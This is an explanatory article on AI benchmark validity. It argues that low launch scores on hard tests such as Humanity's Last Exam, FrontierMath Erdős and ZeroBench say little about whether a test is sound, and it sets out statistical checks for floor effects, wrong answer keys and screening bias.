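# When a Low Score Is Evidence of a Well-Designed Capability Evaluation

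## What a benchmark measures and why low scores are advertised

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders use the scores to judge how fast the technology is improving. People who build a new benchmark often announce that even the best models fail most of it, and they tend to present this as a strength of the benchmark. They may be right if the models fail because they lack an ability the questions require. But models also fail questions when the answer key is wrong, and they fail tasks that nobody could finish under the test conditions.

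### Items, graders and scores

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (HLE), which has 2,500 items in over a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the project, and nearly a thousand academics and other experts wrote the questions. In one item, the test taker must say how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems. An earlier version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

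A grader marks each response right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer that the benchmark's builders consider correct. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. For HLE, Phan and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, which accepted equivalent forms of the reference answer, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer, and earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. Epoch AI's harness, the software around the model during the test, let the model run code while it worked and stopped it after a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

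In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of items the model got right. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE, which means it answered about 200 of the 2,500 questions correctly.

A different scoring rule can change the scores considerably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% on single tries. When a family counted only if the model succeeded on all four prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. When one success in the family was enough, they reached 100%. The prompts and models were the same throughout, so a benchmark builder can sometimes lower the headline score without writing harder questions.

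### From a score to a capability

A benchmark score describes how a model did on a particular set of items, with a particular grader and harness. People usually want to know whether the model has a broader ability, such as doing research mathematics, writing software, or reasoning. The ability the builders want to measure is the benchmark's intended capability. Psychologists call it the construct, and they had to think hard about it because they were testing for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

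Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended capability. The same test can therefore be valid under one interpretation of its scores and not under another. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, give the example of online puzzle games that rank players by their speed and tell them they are smarter than most chief executives. A sudoku time is decent evidence of how fast somebody solves sudoku but very weak evidence of intelligence.

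An AI example is GSM8K, a set of word problems in grade-school maths. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such questions. They are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Low scores call for the same caution. A model that sets a problem up correctly but makes a multiplication error gets the item wrong. If many of its failures are like that, its low score still shows that it does badly on such problems unaided, but is much weaker evidence about its reasoning. GSM8K's creators saw this difficulty and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather fix it within the benchmark, for example by letting models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates.

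Evidence for validity comes in several forms. Evaluators can check whether the items cover the whole of the intended capability. Bean and colleagues point out that in a competition where calculators are forbidden, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made only of such problems would not predict how models do with larger numbers. Evaluators can also check whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, and whether scores predict performance on real work. A low average score is not one of these forms of evidence.

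### The headroom argument

That route starts from a real problem with old benchmarks. Once models get nearly everything right, the scores bunch together at the top of the scale and stop separating stronger models from weaker ones. This is a ceiling effect. Recent results show what it looks like. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard science questions, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must carry out through a computer's command line. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, the company gives scores on both for the same six models:

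| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |

On GPQA Diamond, the first and last models are 3.4 points apart, or about seven questions. With 198 questions and a score near 95%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) is around 1.5 points, so most of the gaps between scores are too small to rank the models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the spread is almost 39 points. With only 66 tasks, the standard error is also larger, about 6 points for a score near 50%, but the spread far exceeds it. The two benchmarks measure different things, and Gemini 3.8 Flash could be much better at science questions than at command-line work. Even so, anyone who had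 only the GPQA Diamond scores would have little basis for choosing among these models.

GPQA Diamond has run out of headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one. A benchmark becomes less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the top. One on which the best model gets 5% has more headroom than one on which it gets 60%, so other things being equal it will stay useful for longer. Builders therefore look for harder items and report low launch scores as proof that they found them.

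HLE was created for this reason. Phan and colleagues begin by noting that leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which limited what anyone could learn from it about the best models. Launch scores on HLE ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. FrontierMath had also launched with low scores in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*, Epoch AI reported that the top models solved less than 2% of the problems, though they scored above 90% on earlier mathematics tests.

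The launch claims for HLE and FrontierMath no longer hold. In OpenAI's September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on HLE with tools. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 has reached 87% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. As a result, evaluators have changed where they look for headroom. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists the full HLE under "Legacy Evaluations", and the company's main index uses a selection of 1,000 HLE questions.

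Benchmark announcements have not changed much. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presented a set of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology as "a true frontier-level benchmark: even the best model scores just 12%".

This argument about headroom is partly right, because a test with a top score of 12% can't have a ceiling effect. But it also depends on the remaining 88 points being attainable, and on models earning them by getting better at the intended capability. If a third of the items had wrong reference answers, a model that answered every question correctly would still lose a third of the points, and the headroom would be that much smaller than it looked.

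### Two conclusions from one low score

A low launch score invites the conclusion that the models lack the capability and the conclusion that the test is well designed, and the two are easy to confuse. "Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al.) draws both. Its abstract says that low accuracy on HLE highlights "a significant gap" between current models and human experts. The caption to a chart comparing HLE with older benchmarks describes the low accuracy on HLE as "demonstrating its effectiveness for measuring advanced, closed-ended, academic capabilities". The paper later adds that the low scores are "partially by design", because HLE's developers tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer.

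Whether a low score reflects well on a test depends partly on whether the models have the capability the test is meant to measure. If they do, a low score counts against the test, because a sound test would have let them show it. So a low score can be evidence of a good test only when the models lack the capability. Even then, the score isn't sufficient evidence, because a model that knows no organic chemistry will fail both a well-made exam on the subject and one with a faulty answer key.

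Treating a low score as evidence that models lack a capability can be circular. Often the main reason to think they lack it is that they scored badly on the new benchmark, and reading the score that way requires already trusting the benchmark. In January 2026, for instance, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, and after re-grading it gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that had solved the problem. The effect was small, since one problem is worth about two percentage points on the tier's 48 private problems. Until the correction, however, anyone reading the scores would have attributed those five failures to the models.

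Showing that a low score reflects a lack of the intended capability takes evidence other than the score. Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis, in which the builders read the failed responses and sort them by cause. If the models failed because they lack the intended capability, that supports the test. If something else caused the failures, such as trouble with the required answer format, the builders have a reason to change the test. Kan and colleagues acknowledge the same need in their announcement of GDPx. They write that it takes real expertise to build a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time and that is "hard for the right reasons", and they accuse popular benchmarks of including tasks that are simply unfair.

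### How often builders make the case for validity

In a November 2025 review, Bean and colleagues examined how common such evidence is. Their review is the broadest so far of how builders of language-model benchmarks justify them. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

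Most of the articles (78.2%) define what they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one ("harmlessness" is an example), so only about 41% of the articles offer a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) present evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0%, around 71 articles, use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare results. About a third (32.4%) include a comparison with human performance, which matters particularly for hard benchmarks because a person's success on an item is one of the clearer signs that the item can be done.

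The reviewers recorded what the articles report, so these percentages don't measure how many of the benchmarks are good. A careful team may have run checks it never wrote up, and the 53.4% includes articles with fairly thin evidence, such as the observation that the tasks come from real programming work. The reviewers also had to use judgement. When a second person reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of a few points between two of the percentages probably means little, but the low figure for statistical testing is hard to explain by these limitations.

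The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, as Bean and colleagues note, and it stops at 2024, before HLE and GDPx came out. The figures therefore describe the habits of academic benchmark builders before then. One has to check each of today's hardest tests to see whether its builders do better.

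## Why a low score alone says little about how well a test was built

A low score is evidence that a hard benchmark is sound, rather than materially flawed, only if a score that low is more probable on a sound benchmark. A reader therefore needs to estimate both probabilities before checking the benchmark in detail. Here, a benchmark is "sound" if models could earn most of the missing points, and would do so by getting better at the intended capability. It is "materially flawed" if something other than a lack of that capability causes enough of the failures to change the conclusion.

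*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the wider the gap between what a test measures and what people use its score to claim, the stronger the evidence of soundness has to be.

### Comparing the likelihoods

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any scores, that a new benchmark has a 60% chance of being sound. Its builders wanted hard questions, so a sound version would probably produce low scores. Call that probability 0.8. A flawed version would probably produce low scores too, because wrong reference answers and broken graders cost models points. Call that 0.7. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The low score then arrives, and Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

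P(sound, given a low score) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.48 / 0.76 ≈ 0.63

The reader has moved only from 60% to 63%, because the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.8 to 0.7, is too close to 1 to change anyone's estimate much. A sceptic who started at 30% would end up at 33%. It's hard to say what the right starting point is. Bean and colleagues found that the vast majority of the benchmarks they reviewed departed from best practice in at least one of five areas. Such a departure needn't be a material flaw, but the finding is a reason not to start near 100%.

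One could argue that the 0.7 should be higher or lower. Some flaws raise scores. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 describes multiple-choice tests on which a model can often find the right option without seeing the question, because the builders made up the wrong options and the right one stands out. A low score is some evidence against such a shortcut, though models may just not have found it yet. Many other flaws lower scores. If a reader puts the probability of a low score from a flawed test at 0.9, the 60% falls to 57%, and the low score counts slightly against the benchmark.

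Agreement between independent experts and the answer key is more useful evidence than a low score. If experts who work through a random sample of the items would nearly always arrive at the reference answer with probability 0.8 for a sound test and 0.1 for a flawed one, then seeing this result raises the probability that the test is sound from 60% to 92%.

A test can have low scores and still contain many invalid questions. *DRBENCHER* (2026) introduced a program that generates questions that require AI research agents to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 20%. Human evaluators judged only 76% of the questions valid, which nobody could have worked out from the model's score. If that share holds for the questions in the test, and invalid ones earn no points, a perfect agent would score about 76%, leaving 56 points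 of headroom above the best model instead of 80. The valid questions may still be hard, since the model got at most about 26% of them right.

### When the builders guarantee the low score

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.7 assume that builders write their questions first and then test models on them. Many builders instead try out candidate questions on current models and drop the ones the models get right. If they do this strictly, those models will score close to zero whether the remaining questions are excellent or broken. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the low score is not evidence of how well the test was built, and the reader's probability stays at 60%.

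One way to make a test that a model fails is to collect questions it has already got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in a footnote to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that this works on any model that makes mistakes. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so it missed about eight of the 198 questions. If somebody published those eight as a new benchmark and the model gave the same answers again, it would score 0%, although neither its knowledge of science nor the quality of the questions would have changed.

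Phan and colleagues used a screening rule of this kind to build HLE. Before a contributor could submit a question, the team tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, at most one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The paper's main text gives the multiple-choice rule slightly differently, saying that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

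At launch, the four models that had screened every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues explain that the scores were above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and guessing sometimes works on multiple-choice questions. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Even so, the caption of one chart presents low accuracy as proof of HLE's effectiveness. In the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published in *Nature*, that chart shows GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, which had all taken part in the screening, so their low scores were close to inevitable.

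The screening rule did not guarantee low scores for other models. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the screening, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. This is decent evidence that HLE was hard for more than the models used to select its questions, but much weaker evidence that the reference answers were right, since wrong reference answers would also have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how far selection alone can push scores down. One of their four datasets was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They filtered it with an algorithm called AFLite, which repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that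 enough of the classifiers get right. Most of the 18 models they tested had scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model's representations, none of the 18 scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%, even though nobody had written any harder questions. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which the human annotators had disagreed.

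Selection can also make later progress look faster than it is. shash42 imagines a benchmark made up of only the 30% of questions that a model gets wrong, so that model scores 0% at launch. A new model that is no better overall but makes its mistakes independently would score 70%. The actual jump would be smaller because, as shash42 acknowledges, real models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

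Screening questions against a model is a reasonable way to leave room for scores to rise, but builders who do this need other evidence of quality. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a language-understanding benchmark, annotators looked for examples that would fool a model but that another person would classify correctly. The second person's agreement is informative because that person could have disagreed.

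### What a low score does establish

A low score does rule out one fault, a ceiling effect for today's models, unless the test is so broken that no one could score much higher. This matters because ceiling effects are common. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones may last a year or two.

The best argument for seeking low scores is statistical. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes one error in twenty. They estimate that detecting the first takes a few thousand items and detecting the second takes a hundred times as many. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor closer to twelve, but even twelve times as many items would be expensive. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 simple language items with ten annotators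 each would cost over $1 million, and questions that only specialists can write would cost far more per item. Because lower scores make the same proportional improvement detectable with fewer items, using harder items is often the cheaper way to tell strong models apart.

Low scores may also help direct research. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to the small tests that programmers write for code that doesn't work yet. It should be designed so that today's models fail it, which gives researchers something to aim at. Konwinski's example was SWE-bench, a software benchmark on which the top score was then 12.5%.

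A low score is some evidence that a benchmark is good, because it shows that the benchmark leaves headroom. Suppose that of 100 new benchmarks, 40 are hard and sound, 30 are too easy for the best models, and 30 produce low scores only because of flaws. Learning that a benchmark has a low score rules out the easy ones and raises the chance that it is a good one from 40% to 57%. All of that gain comes from ruling out the easy benchmarks. The remaining 70 are still split 40 to 30, and the low score doesn't help distinguish the sound ones from the flawed ones. If the builders have already screened out easy questions, they have made most of this gain before they announce any score.

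The other two arguments have the same gap. Bowman and Dahl make their statistical case for datasets that are both difficult and reliable, and they treat validity and accurate annotation as separate requirements. They conclude that collecting examples which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. The comparison with unit tests has this gap because a unit test can also have a bug, and a programmer who trusts it will waste time repairing code that already works. Some benchmark builders have limited difficulty for similar reasons. *ARB* (2023), which introduced a reasoning benchmark, warns against "pathological or overly adversarial" problems. *AutoBencher* (2024), which describes an automatic search for new test sets, says a benchmark should also cover important subjects and reveal something new about how models rank.

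A benchmark needs headroom to rank stronger models, but headroom doesn't make it valid or guarantee a good ranking. A good ranking also requires items that stronger models are more likely to get right. On the filtered MNLI questions, Phang and colleagues found that all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, far from the ceiling. Their ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and most models fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model as they did.

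### Other explanations for a low score

If the score can't settle whether a test is sound, evaluators have to look for observations that would come out differently under each explanation. Five alternatives to real, measurable difficulty are worth checking, roughly in this order:

1. The test may be too hard to measure anything. Every item could be fine, but if all the models score near zero, the differences between them may be mostly luck. This is a floor effect. If the difficulty is usable, stronger models should beat weaker ones by more than chance would produce, and should do so again when evaluators repeat the test. It makes sense to check this first, because methods that rely on the pattern of right and wrong answers have little to work with when nearly every answer is wrong.

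2. The reference answers may be wrong, or the questions may have no single answer. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), a statistical study of existing benchmarks, found many science items that even strong models had little chance of getting right, often because the question was too vague or too broad. Evaluators can ask qualified people to solve the item without seeing the reference answer. If it is merely hard, those who solve it should converge on that answer. If they converge on a different one, or defend several, the item is probably defective.

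3. The grader may reject correct work, or the software environment for a task may make success impossible, for instance because a file is missing. Here evaluators can submit a solution that they know to be correct. If it fails, the models' failures on that item say nothing about their ability. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, asks for grading that is "extremely correct", partly because people quickly write off a test when they disagree with its marking.

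4. The harness or the budget may have held the models back. To find out, evaluators can run the same model on the failed items again with more tokens, better tools or a more realistic prompt. According to shash42, better prompts and the official harnesses are sometimes enough to show that papers on "hard benchmarks" underestimated the models. A big improvement points to the original limits, although that is no fault if the builders meant to measure performance within them.

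5. The items may demand something irrelevant to the intended capability, such as an awkward answer format. Evaluators can change that demand and leave the substance of the task alone. If the difficulty is real, scores should hardly move. Ghosh recounts an extreme case from a study by Sclar and colleagues, in which an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, went from about 6% to about 82% on one task when only the formatting of the prompt changed.

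## Checking whether the score is too low to carry information

Evaluators learn little from a score that a model without the intended capability would also get. On a four-option multiple-choice test, that score is around 25%. On a test with open answers, it is usually near zero, although a score of 3% or even 0% can be informative, depending on how many items the test has and how other models did on it.

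### Chance levels

The chance level is the average score from pure guessing. Individual guessers land above or below it, and how far depends on the number of items. The standard error of a percentage score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of getting an item right and n is the number of items. For 200 four-option items:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

A guesser typically scores within about 3 points of 25%, and about 95% of guessers score between 19% and 31%. A model that gets 29% may know some of the material, but nobody could tell from the score. If one model gets 23% and another gets 29%, both could be guessing.

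The chance level depends on the answer key and the scoring rule, so it's safest to calculate it from both rather than assume it is one divided by the number of options. If option C is the reference answer to 35% of the items, a model that always picks C scores 35%. Some evaluators give credit when at least one of five tries is right, and a model that guesses at random on four-option items would then score 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

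A score well below chance probably means that something other than guessing is lowering it. If a model gets 30 of the 200 items right, or 15%, it has done worse than a guesser would in all but about one in a thousand tests or fewer. The grader may be failing to read the model's answers and marking them wrong, the wrong options may be unusually tempting, or the key may be wrong. Reading the responses will often narrow down the cause. Blank or garbled answers suggest a format problem, while clear answers that repeatedly choose the same wrong option suggest a problem with the options or the key. Screening out questions that models get right can also push scores below chance, and probably did for HLE's screening models on its multiple-choice questions.

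### What zero successes rule out

When answers are open, guessing rarely works and the chance level is close to zero. But a model that gets nothing right doesn't necessarily have a success rate of zero. If it has a chance p of solving each of n independent items, it will solve none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

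p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is roughly 3/n. Zero out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and zero out of 100 with a rate of up to 3%.

A zero on only ten items can still be informative if other systems do well on them. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems in October 2026. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine. A system with a 70% chance on each problem would fail all ten about six times in a million, so the Kimi K3 system was clearly weaker than Astra on this kind of problem. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so none was impossible. The score doesn't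 show how much weaker the Kimi K3 system was. For that, First Proof had to rely on its expert reviewers, who judged the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

### FrontierMath Erdős

A zero is much harder to interpret when nearly every model gets one, as happened with FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. From the website's 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures for the benchmark, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Writing a formal proof is extra work, but it makes wrongly accepted answers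 very unlikely as long as the Lean statement matches the original conjecture.

Low scores were likely from the start, because Bloom chose only problems that nobody was known to have solved, with or without AI. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before.

Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each conjecture, and stopped an attempt when it had cost $300 or run for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 2.9%. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none.

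By the formula above, a model that solves none of the 68 conjectures could still have a true success rate of up to about 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's score of 2.9%. A model with a 2.9% chance of solving each conjecture would solve none of them about 13% of the time, since (66/68)⁶⁸ ≈ 0.13. Another way to compare Astra with a single rival is to look at the conjectures that only one of them solved. There were two, and if the models were equally good, Astra would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time. The benchmark run therefore couldn't rank the five models, because four were tied and the evidence that Astra was better than any one of them was weak.

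Even these figures imply slightly too much confidence, because they are calculated as if the conjectures were independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single insight might settle all seven, though they would find that very surprising. Three others give rival answers to the same question, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

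With so few successes, small decisions about the rules can also change the score a lot. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by excluding a third solution because it had cost $405. Counting it would have raised the score by half, to 4.4%.

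The low score is more useful as evidence that current AI can rarely solve problems like these on a modest budget, and the four zeros support the same conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. That estimate is imprecise, because two successes in 68 are compatible with true success rates from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost between $3,000 and over $80,000.

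### Were the conjectures hard or impossible?

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, in which it varied the setup and allowed larger budgets. Counting the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
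| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjectures 74 and 126 are the two from the benchmark run. Astra solved them on every attempt, always for less than $300, so they were clearly solvable under the test conditions. This also strengthens the evidence that Astra is better than the other four models, at least on these two conjectures. A model with an 80% chance of solving each would fail both only 4% of the time, and all four other models failed both. The 13% figure was calculated as if every conjecture were equally hard for Astra, which the repeated attempts show is wrong. The figure is still a reasonable guide to how a model with Astra's average success rate would do on a new set of 68 similar problems.

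The other three conjectures could also be solved, but every successful attempt cost more than the official limit. The budget therefore kept Astra from earning some of the missing points, at least in those attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Astra's failures are weaker evidence. It made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, 172 in all, and solved none. If Astra could solve a conjecture one time in three, it would still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the 56. It probably can't solve most of them at similar budgets.

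Stronger evidence that the items could be solved came from outside the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 items as solved by 29 October 2026. It counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So at least a quarter of the points were attainable in principle, while Astra earned 3%. But people outside Epoch AI weren't bound by the $300 limit, so their solutions don't show that a model could have earned those points under the benchmark's rules.

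That leaves 51 conjectures that could be very hard or impossible. A conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation has a proof, in which case no model could earn the point. A false conjecture doesn't have this problem, because a disproof counts as a solution. Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a greater risk of including unsolvable problems because it asks for an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable.

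The published solutions also make the benchmark harder to use. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so they couldn't have learned the solutions in training, but later models might. Epoch AI plans to compare models only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoffs. That would leave 51 items for a model trained after all 17 solutions were published, and a score of zero out of 51 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.7%. The remaining items would probably also be harder on average, because the solved ones would be excluded.

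### ZeroBench and its sub-questions

ZeroBench (2025) is a set of 100 difficult questions about images. In one question, the test taker has to work out the total cost of ordering one of everything on a menu photographed from an awkward angle. According to the ZeroBench paper, the builders filtered the questions against existing models to make the test "impossible" for them. All 20 models they tested at launch scored 0% on the first try.

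The builders added 334 easier sub-questions to tell the models apart, each covering a step towards one of the main answers. For the menu, these cover the number of items and the prices of particular ones. Sub-question scores on the ZeroBench website range from 3.4% for Reka Edge to 24.3% for the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and o1 pro all scored between 21% and 23%. The standard error near the top is at least 2.3 points, so the sub-questions separated the weakest models from the strongest but couldn't rank the leaders.

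The builders also gave most of the models five tries at each main question. Scores ranged from 0% to 7% when one correct try was enough. Every model scored 0% when all five had to be correct, so the models sometimes reached a correct answer but never did so reliably.

A year later, the best score had risen to 19% with at least one success in five, and to 6% with five out of five. Newer models have gone further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of its model from summer 2026, gives scores for the more generous rule, with and without the use of Python code:

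| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% |

The closest comparison of ZeroBench scores over time is 7% at launch and 23% now, both with five tries and no Python. Comparing 0% with 46% would be misleading because the 0% is for a single try without tools, while the 46% is for five tries with Python. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, ZeroBench's own leaderboard uses the five-try score, so anyone comparing a new result with the 0% has to check how many tries the new result allowed.

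Claude Fable 5 matched the reference answer to 46 of the 100 questions at least once, so many of the questions were hard rather than impossible. The newer scores still don't support a firm ranking, because with 100 questions the gap between 23% and 17% is only about one standard error of the difference.

### Ways to get more information

ZeroBench's sub-questions are an example of easier linked items. They can show that models are improving even when scores on whole questions stay near zero for a long time, as a rough calculation illustrates. The main questions have 3.4 sub-questions on average. If a model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, and needs all of them, its chance of getting the whole question right is about s^3.4. That is 0.07% for a model that gets 12% of the steps right, 0.8% for one that gets 24%, and about 8% for one that gets 48%. The first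 two models would probably both score 0 or 1 out of 100, although the second is twice as good at the steps.

Partial credit works similarly, by giving points for incomplete or imperfect answers. The main objection to it, which also applies to linked items, is that it may measure something other than the intended capability. Imagine a test of four-step problems on which one model always completes three steps and never the fourth, while another solves a fifth of the problems and completes no steps of the rest. The first model scores 75% and the second 20% if each step earns credit, but the first scores 0% and the second still 20% if only complete solutions count. If the missing step is the one that requires the intended capability, the first model's 75% mostly measures routine work.

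According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which included separate parts and variants of different strength. The agent settled nine statements, but these unambiguously resolved only four of the original problems. In one case it settled only a variant, and the main problem is still open. A benchmark that gave points for every settled statement would overstate the agent's success at solving Erdős problems.

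There is some sign of a mismatch on ZeroBench as well. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did best on the main questions with five tries, getting 7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2%, but it scored lower on the sub-questions, with 19.7% to Claude's 24.3%. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Once more models score above the floor, evaluators can better check whether those with higher partial scores also complete more of the whole tasks.

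All-or-nothing scoring can miss valuable partial results. Showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem is often valuable, for example, but FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for it. Human graders can recognise such work. In an earlier round of First Proof, referees could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this gives a fuller picture, but point out that the judgements are subjective and that referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

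Repeated attempts avoid the objection to partial credit because the task stays the same. They help most when successes are sporadic. A model with a 2% chance on each of 100 items would score zero on a single run about 13% of the time, but it would almost never fail all 500 attempts in five runs. If it instead always solved two items and never solved the other 98, extra runs wouldn't change its score, but they would show that the two successes weren't flukes. For ranking models, averaging over all attempts is better than counting only the best of five, which also rewards erratic guessing.

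When every model fails a test, the simplest remedy is often to add a stronger model or a human expert, who may succeed and show that the items can be done. If First Proof had tested only the Kimi K3 system, its reviewers would have seen zero out of ten and had far less basis for saying whether the system or the choice of problems caused the score. When no stronger test taker is available, builders can add items that current models solve some of the time. These items separate models best, and statisticians measure their contribution with a quantity called Fisher information.

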